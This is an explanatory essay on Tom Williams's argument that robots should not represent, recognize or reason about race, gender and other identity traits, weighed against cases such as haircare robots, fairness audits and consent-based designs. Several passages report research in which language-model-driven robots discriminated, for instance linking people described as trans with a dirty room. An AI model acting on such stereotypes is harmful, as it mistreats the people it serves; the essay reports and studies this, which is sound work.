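# Tom Williams on robots that perceive and reason about race, gender and other identity traits

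## How robots come to classify people, and how Williams came to the question

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of robots that deal with people, such as tutoring robots for children and companion robots for elderly people. Much of the HRI literature relies on, or calls for, robots that can reason about identity characteristics, which are traits such as race, gender, age and cultural background by which societies group people. In *The Eye of the Robot Beholder* (2023), Tom Williams asked whether robots can or should handle such traits at all. Williams is an associate professor at the Colorado School of Mines, where he teaches computer science and runs the MIRRORLab, an interactive robotics laboratory. He received a joint doctorate in computer science and cognitive science from Tufts University in 2017. According to the school's *Faculty Directory*, he works on robots that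 people can talk to in ordinary language, so he is criticizing his own field.

### From a camera image to "sir"

A robot at the reception desk of an office building might classify a visitor by gender as follows (the numbers are illustrative). When the visitor walks in, the robot's camera captures an image. A detector, which is a program that finds people in pictures, draws a bounding box, a rectangle stored as four numbers, around the visitor. The software passes the part of the image inside the box to another program, a classifier, which returns a score of 0.87 for "male" and 0.13 for "female". An engineer has set the threshold at 0.80, so the software writes "male" into the gender field of a new visitor record. A greeting rule looks up that field, and the robot says "Good morning, sir."

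The full title of Williams's 2023 paper names three operations, and this greeting involves all of them. Representation means having a place in the robot's data for a trait, which here is the gender field and the list of values it accepts. A programmer chose both before any visitor arrived. If the list holds only "male" and "female", the robot has no correct entry for a non-binary visitor, no matter how good its camera is.

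Recognition means assigning a value for the trait to a particular person from camera, microphone or other sensor data. The classifier computes which label best fits the pixels, based on earlier pictures that people had labeled. It has no access to the visitor's gender itself. In a common two-label design the scores must add up to one, p(male) + p(female) = 1, so the classifier divides the score between the two labels even when neither applies to the person. The engineer chooses the threshold a score must reach before the robot records a label. At 0.90, the field would have stayed empty and the robot would have needed another greeting.

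Reasoning means using the assigned value to decide what the robot says or does. The greeting rule is a simple case, but the same field could determine how far from the visitor the robot stops or which topics it brings up. Keeping the label is a further decision. If the robot discards a mistaken "male" when the visitor leaves, it will repeat the mistake only if it misclassifies the visitor again. If it keeps the record, it will say "sir" at every later visit, and any other program that reads the record will get the wrong label too.

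None of these steps automatically leads to the next. The robot needs only a bounding box to turn toward the visitor and say good morning. Designers can also have the robot represent a trait without recognizing it, for instance by letting visitors enter their preferred form of address on a touchscreen. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) call this customization, meaning that the user specifies the behavior and the system infers nothing.

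A robot can also reason about a person's traits without recognizing them. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) reports tests of robot control by large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The researchers wrote the personal trait into the model's instructions, so it could change what the robot would do without a camera being involved. In one task, the model had to fill in the distance a robot should keep when dealing with an older person. The researchers said developers could make the same design choice in real deployments, and cautioned that letting a robot's actions depend explicitly on personal characteristics may be a problem in general.

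Recognition can happen where no user would notice it. The AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the social effects of AI, describes face recognition systems that first extract race or gender from an image and then use the result to help identify the person. A reception robot that greets returning visitors by name could therefore contain a gender classifier even if nobody programmed it to choose between "sir" and "madam".

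Even with the gender field deleted, a robot could still misgender people, which means addressing or describing them as a gender that is not theirs. In an August 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, Williams and his co-authors described two ways robots come to misgender people. Designers may try to identify gender from sensor data, as in the reception example, or they may use a language model that draws on gendered cues when it describes people. With such a model, a robot asked who left an umbrella at the desk might answer "the man in the gray coat", and there may be no field, threshold or greeting rule behind that answer for an engineer to inspect. Williams had already encountered a wider problem in *The Eye of the Robot Beholder*. If robots should not handle identity characteristics, it is doubtful whether they should understand or generate descriptions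 of people at all.

HRI researchers had practical reasons for wanting robots to classify people. Andriella and colleagues, summarizing the literature, write that a robot that adapts to the person in front of it can hold that person's attention better, do its task more effectively and be trusted more. They say such adaptation has brought clear benefits in healthcare, education and hospitality. Age, gender and culture look like useful shortcuts for adapting, especially when the robot has just met someone and has no other information about them. Williams calls some of these reasons "well-warranted".

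Whether people see robots as having a race or gender of their own is a different question, which researchers still disputed in 2026. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* reported a study by Jiangen He, Wanqi Zhang and Jessica Barfield in which Americans who chose skin-toned robots for various jobs tended to follow racial stereotypes about those jobs. It also reported a 2022 study by Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban in which a humanoid robot's skin tone had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it.

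### How the position grew

Williams's own interest began with the bodies of robots. In a June 2025 interview with the podcast AI for All Tomorrows, he recalled visiting Bremen as a doctoral student in 2016, when a German AI research institute held its open day. One exhibit was a space exploration robot with a feminine figure. He asked the technician beside it why it had a chest, and the technician said this left room for more computer chips. Years later Williams asked one of the lead designers, who replied, as Williams remembered the message, that the feminine features were a cheap hack to attract attention.

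Mines Magazine's *Building bots to benefit all* reported that Williams and other robotics professors in Colorado wrote an open letter during the anti-racism protests of summer 2020. The letter discussed the part designers play in creating technologies such as facial recognition without consent and predictive policing, which law enforcement can use against marginalized people. Williams also took part in Duke University's program on Cultural Competence in Computing, which trains computer science educators to build related courses, and then designed and taught a course on race and computing at Mines. He told AI for All Tomorrows that the course and the conversations that came out of it pushed him toward writing about race, on which he had found almost nothing in robotics. He thought HRI researchers had by then become much better at discussing gender, but he could still count the people writing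 about race on "a hand and a half".

His first paper on the question was therefore about race alone. Williams (2022), a contribution to a workshop on inclusive HRI, observed that HRI researchers were relying on robots that reason about human traits, while computer vision researchers were promoting methods that would "ostensibly" recognize those traits, including race, automatically. The reception robot shows why this combination matters. HRI supplies the greeting rule and computer vision supplies the classifier, so neither group has to examine the whole sequence. Williams argued that interactive robots should not represent, recognize or reason about race. His grounds were ontological (what race is), perceptual (what a sensor can tell about it) and deployment-oriented (what happens once such robots are in use). He acknowledged that the main worry on the other side is colorblindness, the policy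 of ignoring race, which critics say can leave racial inequality unseen and uncorrected. He considered that worry reasonable but held that his own concerns outweigh it.

A year later, Williams widened the question in *The Eye of the Robot Beholder*, which appeared in the companion proceedings of the 2023 HRI conference as part of alt.HRI, a track for unconventional work. The paper covers age, gender and cultural background as well as race, though race still receives special attention. This broader thesis was harder to defend. Few HRI researchers had been asking for robots that sort people by race, so arguing against such robots challenged little existing work. But a substantial part of the field was already using age and gender or hoping to. Williams nevertheless reached a similar conclusion, that the ontological, perceptual and deployment-oriented concerns outweigh the good reasons for wanting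 the ability. He added that identity characteristics have "spatiotemporal dynamics", meaning that they shift with place and time. A label that a robot stores may therefore no longer apply when the robot uses it again.

The August column in Communications of the ACM turned to robots that speak. It treats identity as one of three problems with such machines, along with privacy and the undue trust that people place in a talking robot. A visitor may never learn that a record lists them as "male", but when the robot says "sir", they and everyone else in the lobby hear the classification. The column adds that a robot can pass on its observations in conversation, so another visitor may hear a label that the person it describes never does. It also covers the gender and race that people read into robots' bodies and voices. This overlaps with the question of how robots classify people, since a single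 robot can both present a gender and assign one.

In 2024 Williams widened his focus from how robots handle identity to how roboticists use power. Williams (2024) presented Matrix-Guided Technology Power Analysis, a method for examining the kinds of power that technologists exercise through design choices, with attention to the history behind those choices. The same year he co-wrote *Robots for Social Justice (R4SJ)*, which sets out a framework for equitable engineering practice in HRI. He used the power analysis to frame his book, *Degrees of Freedom: On Robotics and Social Justice*, which MIT Press released on December 9, 2025. The chapter on robot perception is titled "Bounding Box" (Williams, 2025), after the rectangle that starts the sequence at the reception desk. In *Degrees of Freedom Update 9*, a newsletter about the book, Williams lists the chapter's topics for use in teaching: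 speech recognition (a voice is also sensor data), computer vision, algorithmic categorization, the way race varies across place and time, and biometric surveillance.

### The matrix of domination

Williams structures the book around the matrix of domination, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's account of how power sustains oppression through race, class and gender together, and how people can resist it. Collins distinguishes four domains of power, and Williams asks how roboticists, rather than their robots, exercise power in each.

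Interpersonal power works through everyday dealings between individuals. A designer exercises it by building a reception robot that talks visitors into something they had not planned to do. Cultural power works through norms and stereotypes, as when a company gives its front-desk robot a woman's voice and so suggests that reception is women's work. Structural power lies in institutions and laws, and Williams's example is a roboticist's decision whether to work with the police. Disciplinary power lies in the rules that manage oppression, which Williams called the "informal or formal rules of the game" on AI for All Tomorrows. He counted among them surveillance and the logic by which a society sorts people into races. He thinks robotics researchers who discuss social power have focused almost entirely on the interpersonal kind, asking whether a robot can persuade somebody of something, and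 he included much of his own laboratory's work in this criticism. *From Actuators to Action* (2026), a paper on robotics teaching that Williams wrote with Zhu, Lucena and others, makes the same criticism.

He places robot perception in the disciplinary domain, together with the programs robots use for moral reasoning. The reception robot's gender field, for example, allows only two values, which sets a rule about what a visitor can be. The robot uses its camera to apply that rule to everyone who comes through the door, whether or not they have agreed to it. It can do this without anyone persuading the visitor or any law requiring the classification. A person who does not fit can correct the robot each time or put up with the label. In *Degrees of Freedom Update 3*, Williams (2025) says he wrote the book partly because many people now know the more overt harms of face recognition and language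 models, but few notice how these technologies can reinforce particular ways of dividing people by race and gender.

The domains overlap. The 2023 column discussed the male-or-female label alongside feminine service robots, as another design that perpetuates bias, which sounds cultural in Collins's terms. A mistaken "sir" is also an interpersonal slight. Moving the label into the disciplinary domain shifts attention from the single error to the scheme of categories, which would still apply if the classifier never made a mistake. The matrix does not measure how much harm such a scheme does, and the placement alone will not persuade someone who doubts that a form of address belongs in a theory of oppression. Williams's earlier case does not depend on Collins's theory, however. In 2022 and 2023 he argued from what identity is, what sensors can detect and what happens when robots go into use,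 and readers who do not accept the theory still have to answer those arguments.

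## Williams's case against robots that classify people by race and gender

*DEI HRI 2022 Proceedings* (2022) lists Williams's workshop paper as *Race in the Eye of the Robot Beholder*, with a subtitle that begins with the word "Against". Williams replaced "Against" with "Ethical Risks of" in the title of his broader 2023 paper, though his conclusion was much the same. The milder title suits the broader argument, which is strongest for race and weaker for some of the traits he added.

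His three concerns roughly match the three operations in the title. The ontological concern is about representation, specifically whether a data field can hold race or gender at all. The perceptual concern is about recognition, and the deployment concern is about what people do with the labels once a robot has them. A roboticist who answers one concern still has to answer the other two.

### Race as a value in a data field

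Race does not fit a data field with a fixed list of values the way blood type does, which is the point of Williams's phrase "spatiotemporal dynamics". The list of blood types is the same in every country, each person has one type, and a type recorded today will almost certainly be right in ten years.

For example, the US Census Bureau would have counted a woman born in Chicago in 1965 to parents from India as white in 1970 and as Asian in 1980, when it added "Asian Indian" to the form. If she later moved to Paris, the French census would not record her race. A robot's race field for her could therefore correctly hold "white", "Asian" or nothing, depending on which country's categories the programmer used and from what year.

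The classifier has the same problem. Engineers train it on photographs that people have labeled, and labelers using the 1970 list would label her photograph differently from labelers using the 1980 list, even if both groups followed their instructions. Collecting more photographs cannot settle which group is right, because the disagreement comes from the lists rather than her face.

Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise this objection against machine learning in general. They argue that its racial categories come from the United States and fit other places poorly, particularly Europe, where such categories are uncommon. They add that rigid categories erase the experience of mixed-race people. A data field that accepts only one value makes a man with a Black mother and a white father leave out one parent's race. The US census first let people mark more than one race in 2000.

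The ontological concern does not make race impossible to store. Instead of "white", a robot could record "white, under the US census of 1970", and that entry would stay true. But the entry only records how an agency once classified people, so the robot couldn't use it alone to decide how to greet someone or how close to stand. It would also have to assume how people in that category like to be treated, and that assumption is hard to distinguish from a racial stereotype.

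Williams thinks race matters even in countries where the census doesn't record it. He told AI for All Tomorrows that scientists in the Netherlands had objected to his talks by saying that race was an American problem, an objection he called ahistorical. He accepts that the history differs from country to country. A roboticist who took his point about place seriously would have to learn how people in each country draw racial lines, including countries with no official list of racial categories.

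### The male-or-female label as a political claim

Gender categories also vary, and a person's gender can change during their life. Williams and his co-authors went further on gender, writing in the August 2023 column *Voice in the Machine* that a robot designed to label everyone male or female "makes a political claim asserting a binary nature of gender". They added that anyone who uses or communicates the labels spreads the claim. Their objection is to having only two categories, so it applies even when the robot correctly greets a man as "sir".

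Engineers may object to the word "political" because they routinely simplify without denying what they leave out, just as a shop that stocks only whole shoe sizes isn't denying that half sizes exist. The column's answer has to rest on the effects of a robot's speech. Williams et al. argue that having a body makes a robot more trusted and obeyed, while speech makes it seem more intelligent, so people listen to talking robots even on subjects where the robots have no competence. A bystander might then assume that the robot's sorting of visitors is well founded. This is plausible, but the column cites no experiment in which hearing a robot say "sir" or "madam" changed anyone's beliefs about gender. The closest support it offers is earlier work by Jackson and Williams on robots weakening people's moral norms.

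The column also cites a 2021 article by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Madeleine Pape and Alex Hanna, who coined "auto-essentialization" for automated technology that revives the idea that groups of people differ in their essence, an idea they trace to colonial rule. In their account, European colonizers used the two-gender scheme to rank and control other peoples, and today's face analysis still uses white faces as the standard for what a man or a woman looks like. If they are right, a designer who deletes the race field but keeps the gender field has not removed race from the system. An engineer can accept the simpler complaint about the two-item list without accepting this historical thesis.

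### What a camera or microphone can detect

Adding "non-binary" to the list would answer the objection that the categories are binary, but the classifier would then have to identify non-binary people by sight, and they have no characteristic look. The perceptual concern starts from this gap between appearance and identity, which the anthropologist Nina Dewi Toft Djanegara explains for both race and gender in *How do we want to be recognized?*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. Race is a social category that people link to physical features but that is not equivalent to them, so nobody can definitively recognize a person's race from a picture. People often express gender through dress and presentation, but an observer cannot establish it from appearance alone. Visual cues, she writes, "can suggest membership within a social group but they do not define it."

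A 2019 study shows where software went wrong when it guessed people's gender, as a robot might do to greet someone. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker examined ten commercial services for analyzing faces or labeling images, and tested five of them on Instagram photographs of people who had tagged their own gender. The researchers collected 350 photographs for each of seven hashtags, including #woman, #transman and #nonbinary. On average, the gender classifiers were right for 98.3 percent of the women and 97.6 percent of the men. They labeled trans men as women up to 38 percent of the time. They were wrong every time for people who had tagged themselves agender, genderqueer or non-binary, because the services returned only male or female.

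Those percentages are out of date because the companies have since changed their products. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire gender prediction from its face service. Better software could plausibly reduce the errors for trans men, but it could not have reduced the 100 percent error rate for non-binary people, because none of the available labels was correct for them.

An average can hide such a failure. Suppose that 1 percent of visitors to an office are non-binary, and that the robot's classifier mislabels all of them but is right for 98 percent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0, or about 97 percent. A building manager who looked only at that figure would think the product was excellent, even though it would mislabel a non-binary employee at the desk every morning.

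Human receptionists also guess from appearance and misgender people. Toft Djanegara replies that recognition between people is mutual and ongoing, whereas computer vision makes a one-sided visual assessment. This difference is real, but engineers could reduce it by letting visitors correct the robot and having it remember the correction. The problem of scale is harder to fix through design, because if a company installs the same classifier in a thousand lobbies, someone it misclassifies in one will probably be misclassified in the others.

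Voices raise the same problem. Williams told AI for All Tomorrows that people who hear a phone's voice assistant immediately give it a race and a gender, although a phone has neither. A classifier trained on listeners' labels would copy their habit of assigning a gender to any voice, and high agreement with those labels would show only that it had done so.

Appearance does carry the relevant information in one sense, because race is partly something that other people ascribe to a person. A shop guard who follows a customer is reacting to how the customer looks, and a classifier might predict that reaction quite well. The perceptual concern therefore counts most against robots that claim to detect how people identify, and much less against software that predicts how others in a particular place will see them. The concern applies to a reception robot choosing between "sir" and "madam", because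 the right choice depends on how the visitor identifies.

### Misgendering and misracializing people aloud

The column describes two ways a robot can misgender people, through deliberate classification and through a language model's choice of words. Both can also lead it to "mis-racialize" people, Williams et al.'s term for describing them as a race that is not theirs. Given a camera image and a request to describe the visitor, a language model might produce "an Asian woman in her thirties", guessing the visitor's race, gender and age. It may make such guesses even without an image. If a colleague tells the robot that a nurse left a message, the model might refer to the nurse as "she". Removing the gender classifier would not stop this, because the pronoun choice comes from patterns in the model's training text.

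The column lists trauma and the reinforcement of stereotyping as harms of mischaracterizing people. It also suggests that biased robot designs affect who can imagine becoming a roboticist, which would in turn affect the next generation of designs. It doesn't measure these effects. Toft Djanegara likewise calls a label that contradicts a person's own identity "an injurious form of misrecognition", citing the 2019 study among others, but that study measured how often software was wrong, not how much the errors hurt. The harm probably varies a great deal. A visitor may shrug off one wrong "sir", but if a robot says it to a trans employee in a full lobby, it could reveal to her colleagues that she is trans, which she had chosen to keep private.

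### Labels and surveillance

Surveillance is a worry even if a robot's labels are correct and well chosen. Williams et al. point out that any robot that can perceive people can serve as a mobile surveillance tool, and one that understands speech can also record and interpret nearby conversations. Unlike a fixed security camera, a robot can follow someone down a corridor.

A stored label adds to this by making people searchable. Suppose the police ask the office building's managers for a list of everyone of a certain race who came in on Tuesday. If the robot had recorded each visitor's race, a clerk could produce the list with one query, whereas with only video, somebody would have to watch a day of footage and judge each face. A more accurate classifier would make the surveillance more effective because the list would have fewer errors.

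Williams treats this as a present danger. He told AI for All Tomorrows that the exhibition hall at a large robotics conference in 2025 held mostly humanoid robots and robot dogs, and that the dogs were chiefly for security or defense. People may also change their behavior when a machine is monitoring them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns of such "chilling effects" from smart cameras, and is most concerned about people who stop exercising rights such as the right to protest.

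Computer vision researchers have usually responded to criticism by improving accuracy for the groups their systems served worst, particularly darker-skinned women. Toft Djanegara objects to how they have collected the data to do this. Some took photographs from the internet without the knowledge of the people in them. Google contractors gave Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta five-dollar gift cards in exchange for face scans. She asks whether researchers should gather more data about people the authorities already watch closely, to build better tools for watching them. Heynen (2020), in *Biometric Aesthetics*, rejects reform altogether. He argues that projects such as IBM's Diversity in Faces, which was meant to correct inequities in face analysis, cannot overcome contradictions in the science itself, and that face recognition is inseparable from repressive surveillance.

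Heynen's conclusion is too strong for a reception robot that computes a label, greets the person and deletes the label a second later. Such a robot may still misgender people, but it leaves no stored labels for the police to search. How serious the surveillance concern is depends on what a particular installation stores and who can access it, and both can change after deployment. For example, a software update could turn on storage in all the robots at once.

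### How far the argument extends beyond race

All three concerns apply fully to race, the only trait Williams covered in 2022. Racial categories differ between countries and between censuses, no one can determine a person's category from a picture, and states have long used racial labels against the people given them.

Most of this also applies to gender. The perceptual concern applies just as strongly, and misgendering is the clearest case of harm in the column. The ontological concern is easier to meet because a visitor can enter a form of address. That entry may need updating, but the robot can use it directly to greet the person, which it couldn't do with any entry in a race field.

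The ontological and perceptual concerns have much less force for age than for race and gender. A date of birth is the same in Chicago and Paris, and a robot that stores one can work out the person's age at every later visit. Categories such as "elderly" vary with place and period, but the number of years does not. A camera's estimate of age may be ten years off, but there is a correct answer, and an engineer can measure the error against birth dates. An argument against handling age must therefore rest mainly on deployment. A robot that correctly estimates that a visitor is eighty may still do harm if its designers programmed it to speak slowly and loudly to people of that age.

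Some robots cannot avoid detecting physical features that people associate with race. A robot that combs or braids hair has to detect its thickness and straightness, and *Inclusion in Assistive Haircare Robotics* (2024) notes that certain ranges of these properties, combined with color, may be associated with people of a certain race. According to the paper, these robots will reason about identity at least implicitly. It also reports the worry that explicit identification could spread prejudiced ideas of race and gender. Williams's ontological objection applies once a programmer uses a measurement to assign someone a race, but not to the measurement itself, such as hair thickness in micrometers.

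### "Who left this bag?"

Williams was troubled that his argument might rule out describing people at all. For example, the reception robot's camera records a visitor putting a bag down by the desk at 9:40. A security guard later points to the bag and asks the robot who left it.

The obvious answer, "a man", requires the robot to classify the visitor's gender and may do little to identify him. If eight people came in that morning, four of them men and only one in a green jacket, "a man" leaves four possibilities, while "someone in a green jacket" leaves one. Clothes, luggage and position in the room often distinguish a person better than gender does, and mentioning them makes no claim about who the person is.

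Descriptions of clothes are not always neutral, though. If the robot reports "someone in a turban" or "someone in a headscarf", the guard will think of a religion and perhaps an ethnic group, even if the robot has no field for either. "Someone with tightly curled black hair" will similarly suggest a race. To prevent the guard from inferring these categories from a purely visual description, the designers would have to decide which visible features count as signs of identity, and those features vary from place to place, just as racial categories do.

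The robot could leave out appearance and say that the owner came in at 9:40 and took the elevator to the third floor. This avoids guessing the visitor's race or gender, but it tells the guard where the visitor went, which may be worse for the visitor than being described as a man. Giving a name would be more exact, but would require a sign-in record or face recognition. The robot could also decline to describe anyone and offer to announce that there is a bag at the desk. That would be enough for a forgotten lunch, but it would not satisfy a guard who suspects that the bag is dangerous.

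Descriptions that use race or gender are harder to avoid when the robot is listening, because someone else chooses the words. If the guard says "Give it back to the woman who was just here" and two people have just left the desk, the robot has to work out which one the guard means. It could classify both by gender and risk handing the bag to the wrong person. Or it could ask what she was wearing or which way she went, and find the owner without assigning a gender to anyone.

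That works as long as the two people differ in some other way the guard noticed. If both wore dark suits and left by the same door, gender may be the only difference the guard can describe, and the robot must either use it or say that it can't tell which person the guard means.

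## The case for robots that take identity into account, and the evidence on each disagreement

Refusing to have robots handle identity has drawbacks, and the case against Williams is that in some work those drawbacks are far more serious than a robot handing a bag to the wrong visitor.

Treating everyone alike is not always fair. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* mostly documents discrimination, but it also argues that personal characteristics matter to many of robots' tasks with people. A robot that served a toddler and an adult equal portions would leave the adult hungry. Some disabled people need more time and support from a robot than other users do. Some groups face greater danger in disasters, which gives a rescue robot a reason to reach them first.

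People can also benefit when a machine knows their identity. Research reviewed in *Inclusion in Assistive Haircare Robotics* suggests that linking an identity to a user can affirm that identity, help distribute resources fairly and make the user less likely to encounter content that causes dysphoria, the distress some trans people feel when their body or the way others treat them doesn't match their gender. For example, a trans woman who has told her companion robot that she is a woman may well want it to remember that.

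The evidence Andriella and colleagues cite on personalization leaves open whether a robot tutor needs to know anyone's gender or race. In one experiment, people learned more from a personalized tutoring robot in the room with them than from personalized tutoring by voice or on a screen. All three tutors adapted to the learner, so the result concerns the robot's physical presence. Andriella and colleagues also describe two useful robots that adapt to what a person does: a tutor that adjusts its feedback to a child's pace and an assistive robot that fits its reminders to an older adult's routine.

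Using group traits is most tempting when a robot has just met someone and has no behavior to learn from. Andriella and colleagues warn that this is also when systems tend to fall back on stereotypes, which can then become self-confirming. Suppose a tutoring robot assumes that a girl will struggle with math and gives her easy problems. She solves them, so the robot's predictions look accurate, and she never gets the hard problem that would prove them wrong. They add that personalization can dehumanize people even when the robot's information is correct, if the robot treats a profile as the whole person, though they acknowledge that this claim rests more on concepts than on experiments. They take no position on personalization as a whole, but their analysis supports learning about individuals much more than sorting people into groups, the practice Williams objects to.

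### A robot that combs hair

Haircare robots are a harder case for Williams because they have to measure a feature tied to identity. Possible users include older adults who can no longer manage their own hair and neurodivergent people who find salons overwhelming. According to *Inclusion in Assistive Haircare Robotics*, a combing strategy meant for straight hair can permanently damage curly hair. A robot that used one strategy on everyone to treat them equally would harm some users and not others.

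The researchers conclude that haircare requires "some degree of identity-related classification", but they propose that the robot classify hair by length, thickness and curliness, without considering race at the perception stage. It would choose its tools, speed and force to suit the hair, and follow the user's request for the style. Even physical categories of hair have a historical link to race, since early researchers sorted hair partly in order to sort races. Scientists who build newer schemes often try to sample the whole world's population, which can reintroduce current ideas about race.

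Williams could accept nearly all of this, since measuring hair assigns nobody a race. But the researchers also want the robot to refuse requests that would do social harm, such as cultural appropriation, when someone takes a hairstyle from a culture that isn't theirs in a way its members find offensive. A robot can't judge a request for dreadlocks to be appropriation unless it knows or guesses the customer's background. If it asked, it would be checking people's ancestry before doing their hair. The proposal therefore conflicts with the researchers' own advice to avoid considering identity explicitly. The robot could avoid this conflict by doing the style for anyone who wants it, but it would then sometimes help with a style that other people resent.

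The paper makes a design argument and describes a plan to interview about 60 haircare professionals, caretakers and people with limited mobility. Such interviews could show whether users want a robot like this to know anything about them beyond their hair and chosen style.

### "Ethical non-use" and three alternatives

*Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2024 workshop paper by Bryant and Howard, applies Williams's question to facial expressions and compares four designs. In the first, ethical non-use, the robot has no expression recognition. In the second, visible cue perception, it may register a smile but may not conclude that the person is happy. The third turns recognition on only with the user's explicit consent. The fourth has built-in rules about the contexts where recognition is appropriate, so users don't have to decide each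 time. Bryant and Howard rate the privacy risks of each design as follows.

| Risk | Ethical non-use | Visible cues only | Informed consent | Rules for each context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of privacy | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Algorithmic bias | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Data misuse | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Consent mismanagement | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Non-use was almost certain to rate best, because every row in the table is a risk of using the technology. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgments. The table omits the drawbacks of non-use, such as a therapy robot missing a patient's grimace of pain. Bryant and Howard discuss such drawbacks in their text, warning that a robot unable to read expressions may seem to lack basic social skills. They recommend non-use where privacy matters most and consent where the benefits are large, and they call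 the design with built-in context rules aspirational.

Only part of this comparison applies to identity. A robot limited to visible cues could register a smile, a green jacket or curly hair, but not a person's race. Consent applies better, because a visitor can agree to let a robot remember how to address them. Bryant and Howard also read Williams as opposing identity recognition "in most cases", which allows exceptions.

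### Does ignoring race do more harm than labeling it?

Suppose the reception robot is slower to notice Black visitors. If nothing in its data refers to race, its log will show that some visitors waited longer, but not what they had in common. Critics of colorblindness have long made this complaint about institutions, and it applies at least as strongly to machines, since a robot has no colleague who might spot the pattern. Bryant and Howard report that Williams anticipated it: people might call a robot racist if it can't recognize race, because it could ignore the social realities of race. Williams granted the worry in 2022 but held that his own concerns outweigh it.

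His argument allows the more specific reply that a race classifier inside the robot would be bad at finding the problem. If the robot's detector misses a visitor, it draws no bounding box and the classifier has nothing to label, so the robot's racial statistics would leave out the people it had treated worst. The robot would sometimes mislabel the race of people it did detect, and it would build up the searchable record that makes surveillance easier.

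Testing for discrimination from outside has a precedent in human institutions. In France, researchers have measured hiring discrimination by sending employers matched job applications under different names. They learned how employers treated each group without the employers recording anyone's race.

Colorblindness could also leave a robot unable to understand what is happening around it. In their 2023 column, Williams et al. suggest that a robot could show that sexism is serious by responding carefully when it observes it, while a weak response might be taken as approval. Such a robot needs some concept of gender. It can recognize the sentence "women can't do this job" as sexist without deciding the gender of anyone in the room. But if a manager keeps interrupting the women on a team, the robot can't detect the sexism without knowing who the women are. A blanket ban on reasoning about gender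 would therefore prevent robots from giving some of the help Williams et al. hope for.

No experiment in this literature measures both harms together, so the claim that one outweighs the other remains a judgment. A trial could compare robots that use race labels to correct unequal waiting times with robots that engineers correct after outside tests, and count the remaining gaps and the wrong labels. It would be less useful for assessing surveillance, which depends on who obtains the records years later. On present evidence, the colorblindness objection is a strong reason to measure how robots treat people of different races, but it gives only weak support for having robots identify anyone's race.

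Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as an image of a face, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, so the ban stops a reception robot in Brussels from inferring a visitor's race but doesn't stop it from inferring gender to choose between "sir" and "madam". The article exempts the labeling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some categorization by law enforcement. Its ban on inferring emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools comes close to ethical non-use there, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons.

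### Fairness audits without a classifier in the robot

Auditors can't compare how a robot treats different groups without knowing who belongs to each one. These comparisons matter for safety, because a moving robot could injure someone it fails to detect. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* cites earlier audits in which person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and darker-skinned people.

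The people in the test can supply the labels themselves. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) audited a robot with 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had agreed to research use and stated their own race and sex. The robot received only the photographs, and the researchers used the labels to compare how it treated each group. They also argued that using machine learning to predict ethnicity or gender is inappropriate. This kind of audit is compatible with Williams's case against robots that represent race, because only the auditors use the labels.

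Self-reported labels share some of the problems he raises. Hundt and colleagues criticized the database's racial categories as centered on the United States, and its only options for gender were "male" and "female". They looked for a way to include non-binary people, but the one suitable dataset they found consisted largely of drag queens and other performers and lacked explicit consent. After consulting the community, they decided that a new dataset might do more harm than good even if the people in it consented. The audit therefore couldn't measure how the robot treated non-binary people.

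Small samples also limit audits. If a detector misses 2 percent of people in one group and 6 percent in another, auditors need roughly 370 people from each group for an 80 percent chance of finding the difference at the usual significance level. A company that sells thousands of robots could recruit that many, but a university laboratory would find it much harder, especially for combined groups such as older Black women.

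A laboratory audit may also miss problems that arise only in use, such as glare from a lobby's windows that affects some skin tones more than others. The building's owner could check for these by asking visitors, in a short voluntary survey, how the robot treated them and which groups they belong to, and keeping the answers from the robot. If results from several buildings matched the laboratory's, auditors would have little reason to want a classifier in the lobby. If the results differed, and too few visitors answered the survey to explain why, the case for demographic data from the robot itself would be stronger. Someone outside the system would still have to look for bias, because Andriella and colleagues point out that a system that keeps confirming its own assumptions will register this as success.

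### Can asking replace inferring?

Asking people how they want to be addressed is plainly better than guessing. *Inclusion in Assistive Haircare Robotics* cites interviews with developers and users of AI systems that led to three conditions for any explicit record of identity: it should be optional, the user should be able to change it, and the user should be able to withdraw it at any time. A record that meets these conditions answers much of Williams's worry about traits that shift with time and place.

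Asking people also has drawbacks. Andriella and colleagues note that configuring a robot takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to answer, and a robot that questioned everyone in a busy corridor would be a nuisance. The robot may also mishear the answer, because speech recognition handles some dialects badly. People may lie if they suspect the robot will repeat what they say or treat them worse for it.

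They would sometimes be right to suspect that. *LLM-Driven Robots* describes a "paradox of inclusion", in which a more specific and respectful label led to worse treatment. When the researchers described someone to a language model as a "trans woman" or "trans man", the model associated that person with a dirty room, which it didn't do for "woman" or "man". Even if a robot avoids recognition errors by asking people politely about their identity and recording their answers correctly, passing those answers to a language model could still lead it to discriminate.

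The robot can avoid some of this by asking what the person wants. It can ask "How should I address you?" before greeting someone, and "Would you like me to speak more slowly?" to help a visitor who is hard of hearing without estimating their age. Williams's argument allows the reply that a robot rarely needs to know someone's identity traits to act on their preferences. In an emergency the robot may have no time to ask, but it can often respond to signs that someone needs help, such as not moving, before it considers what group they belong to.

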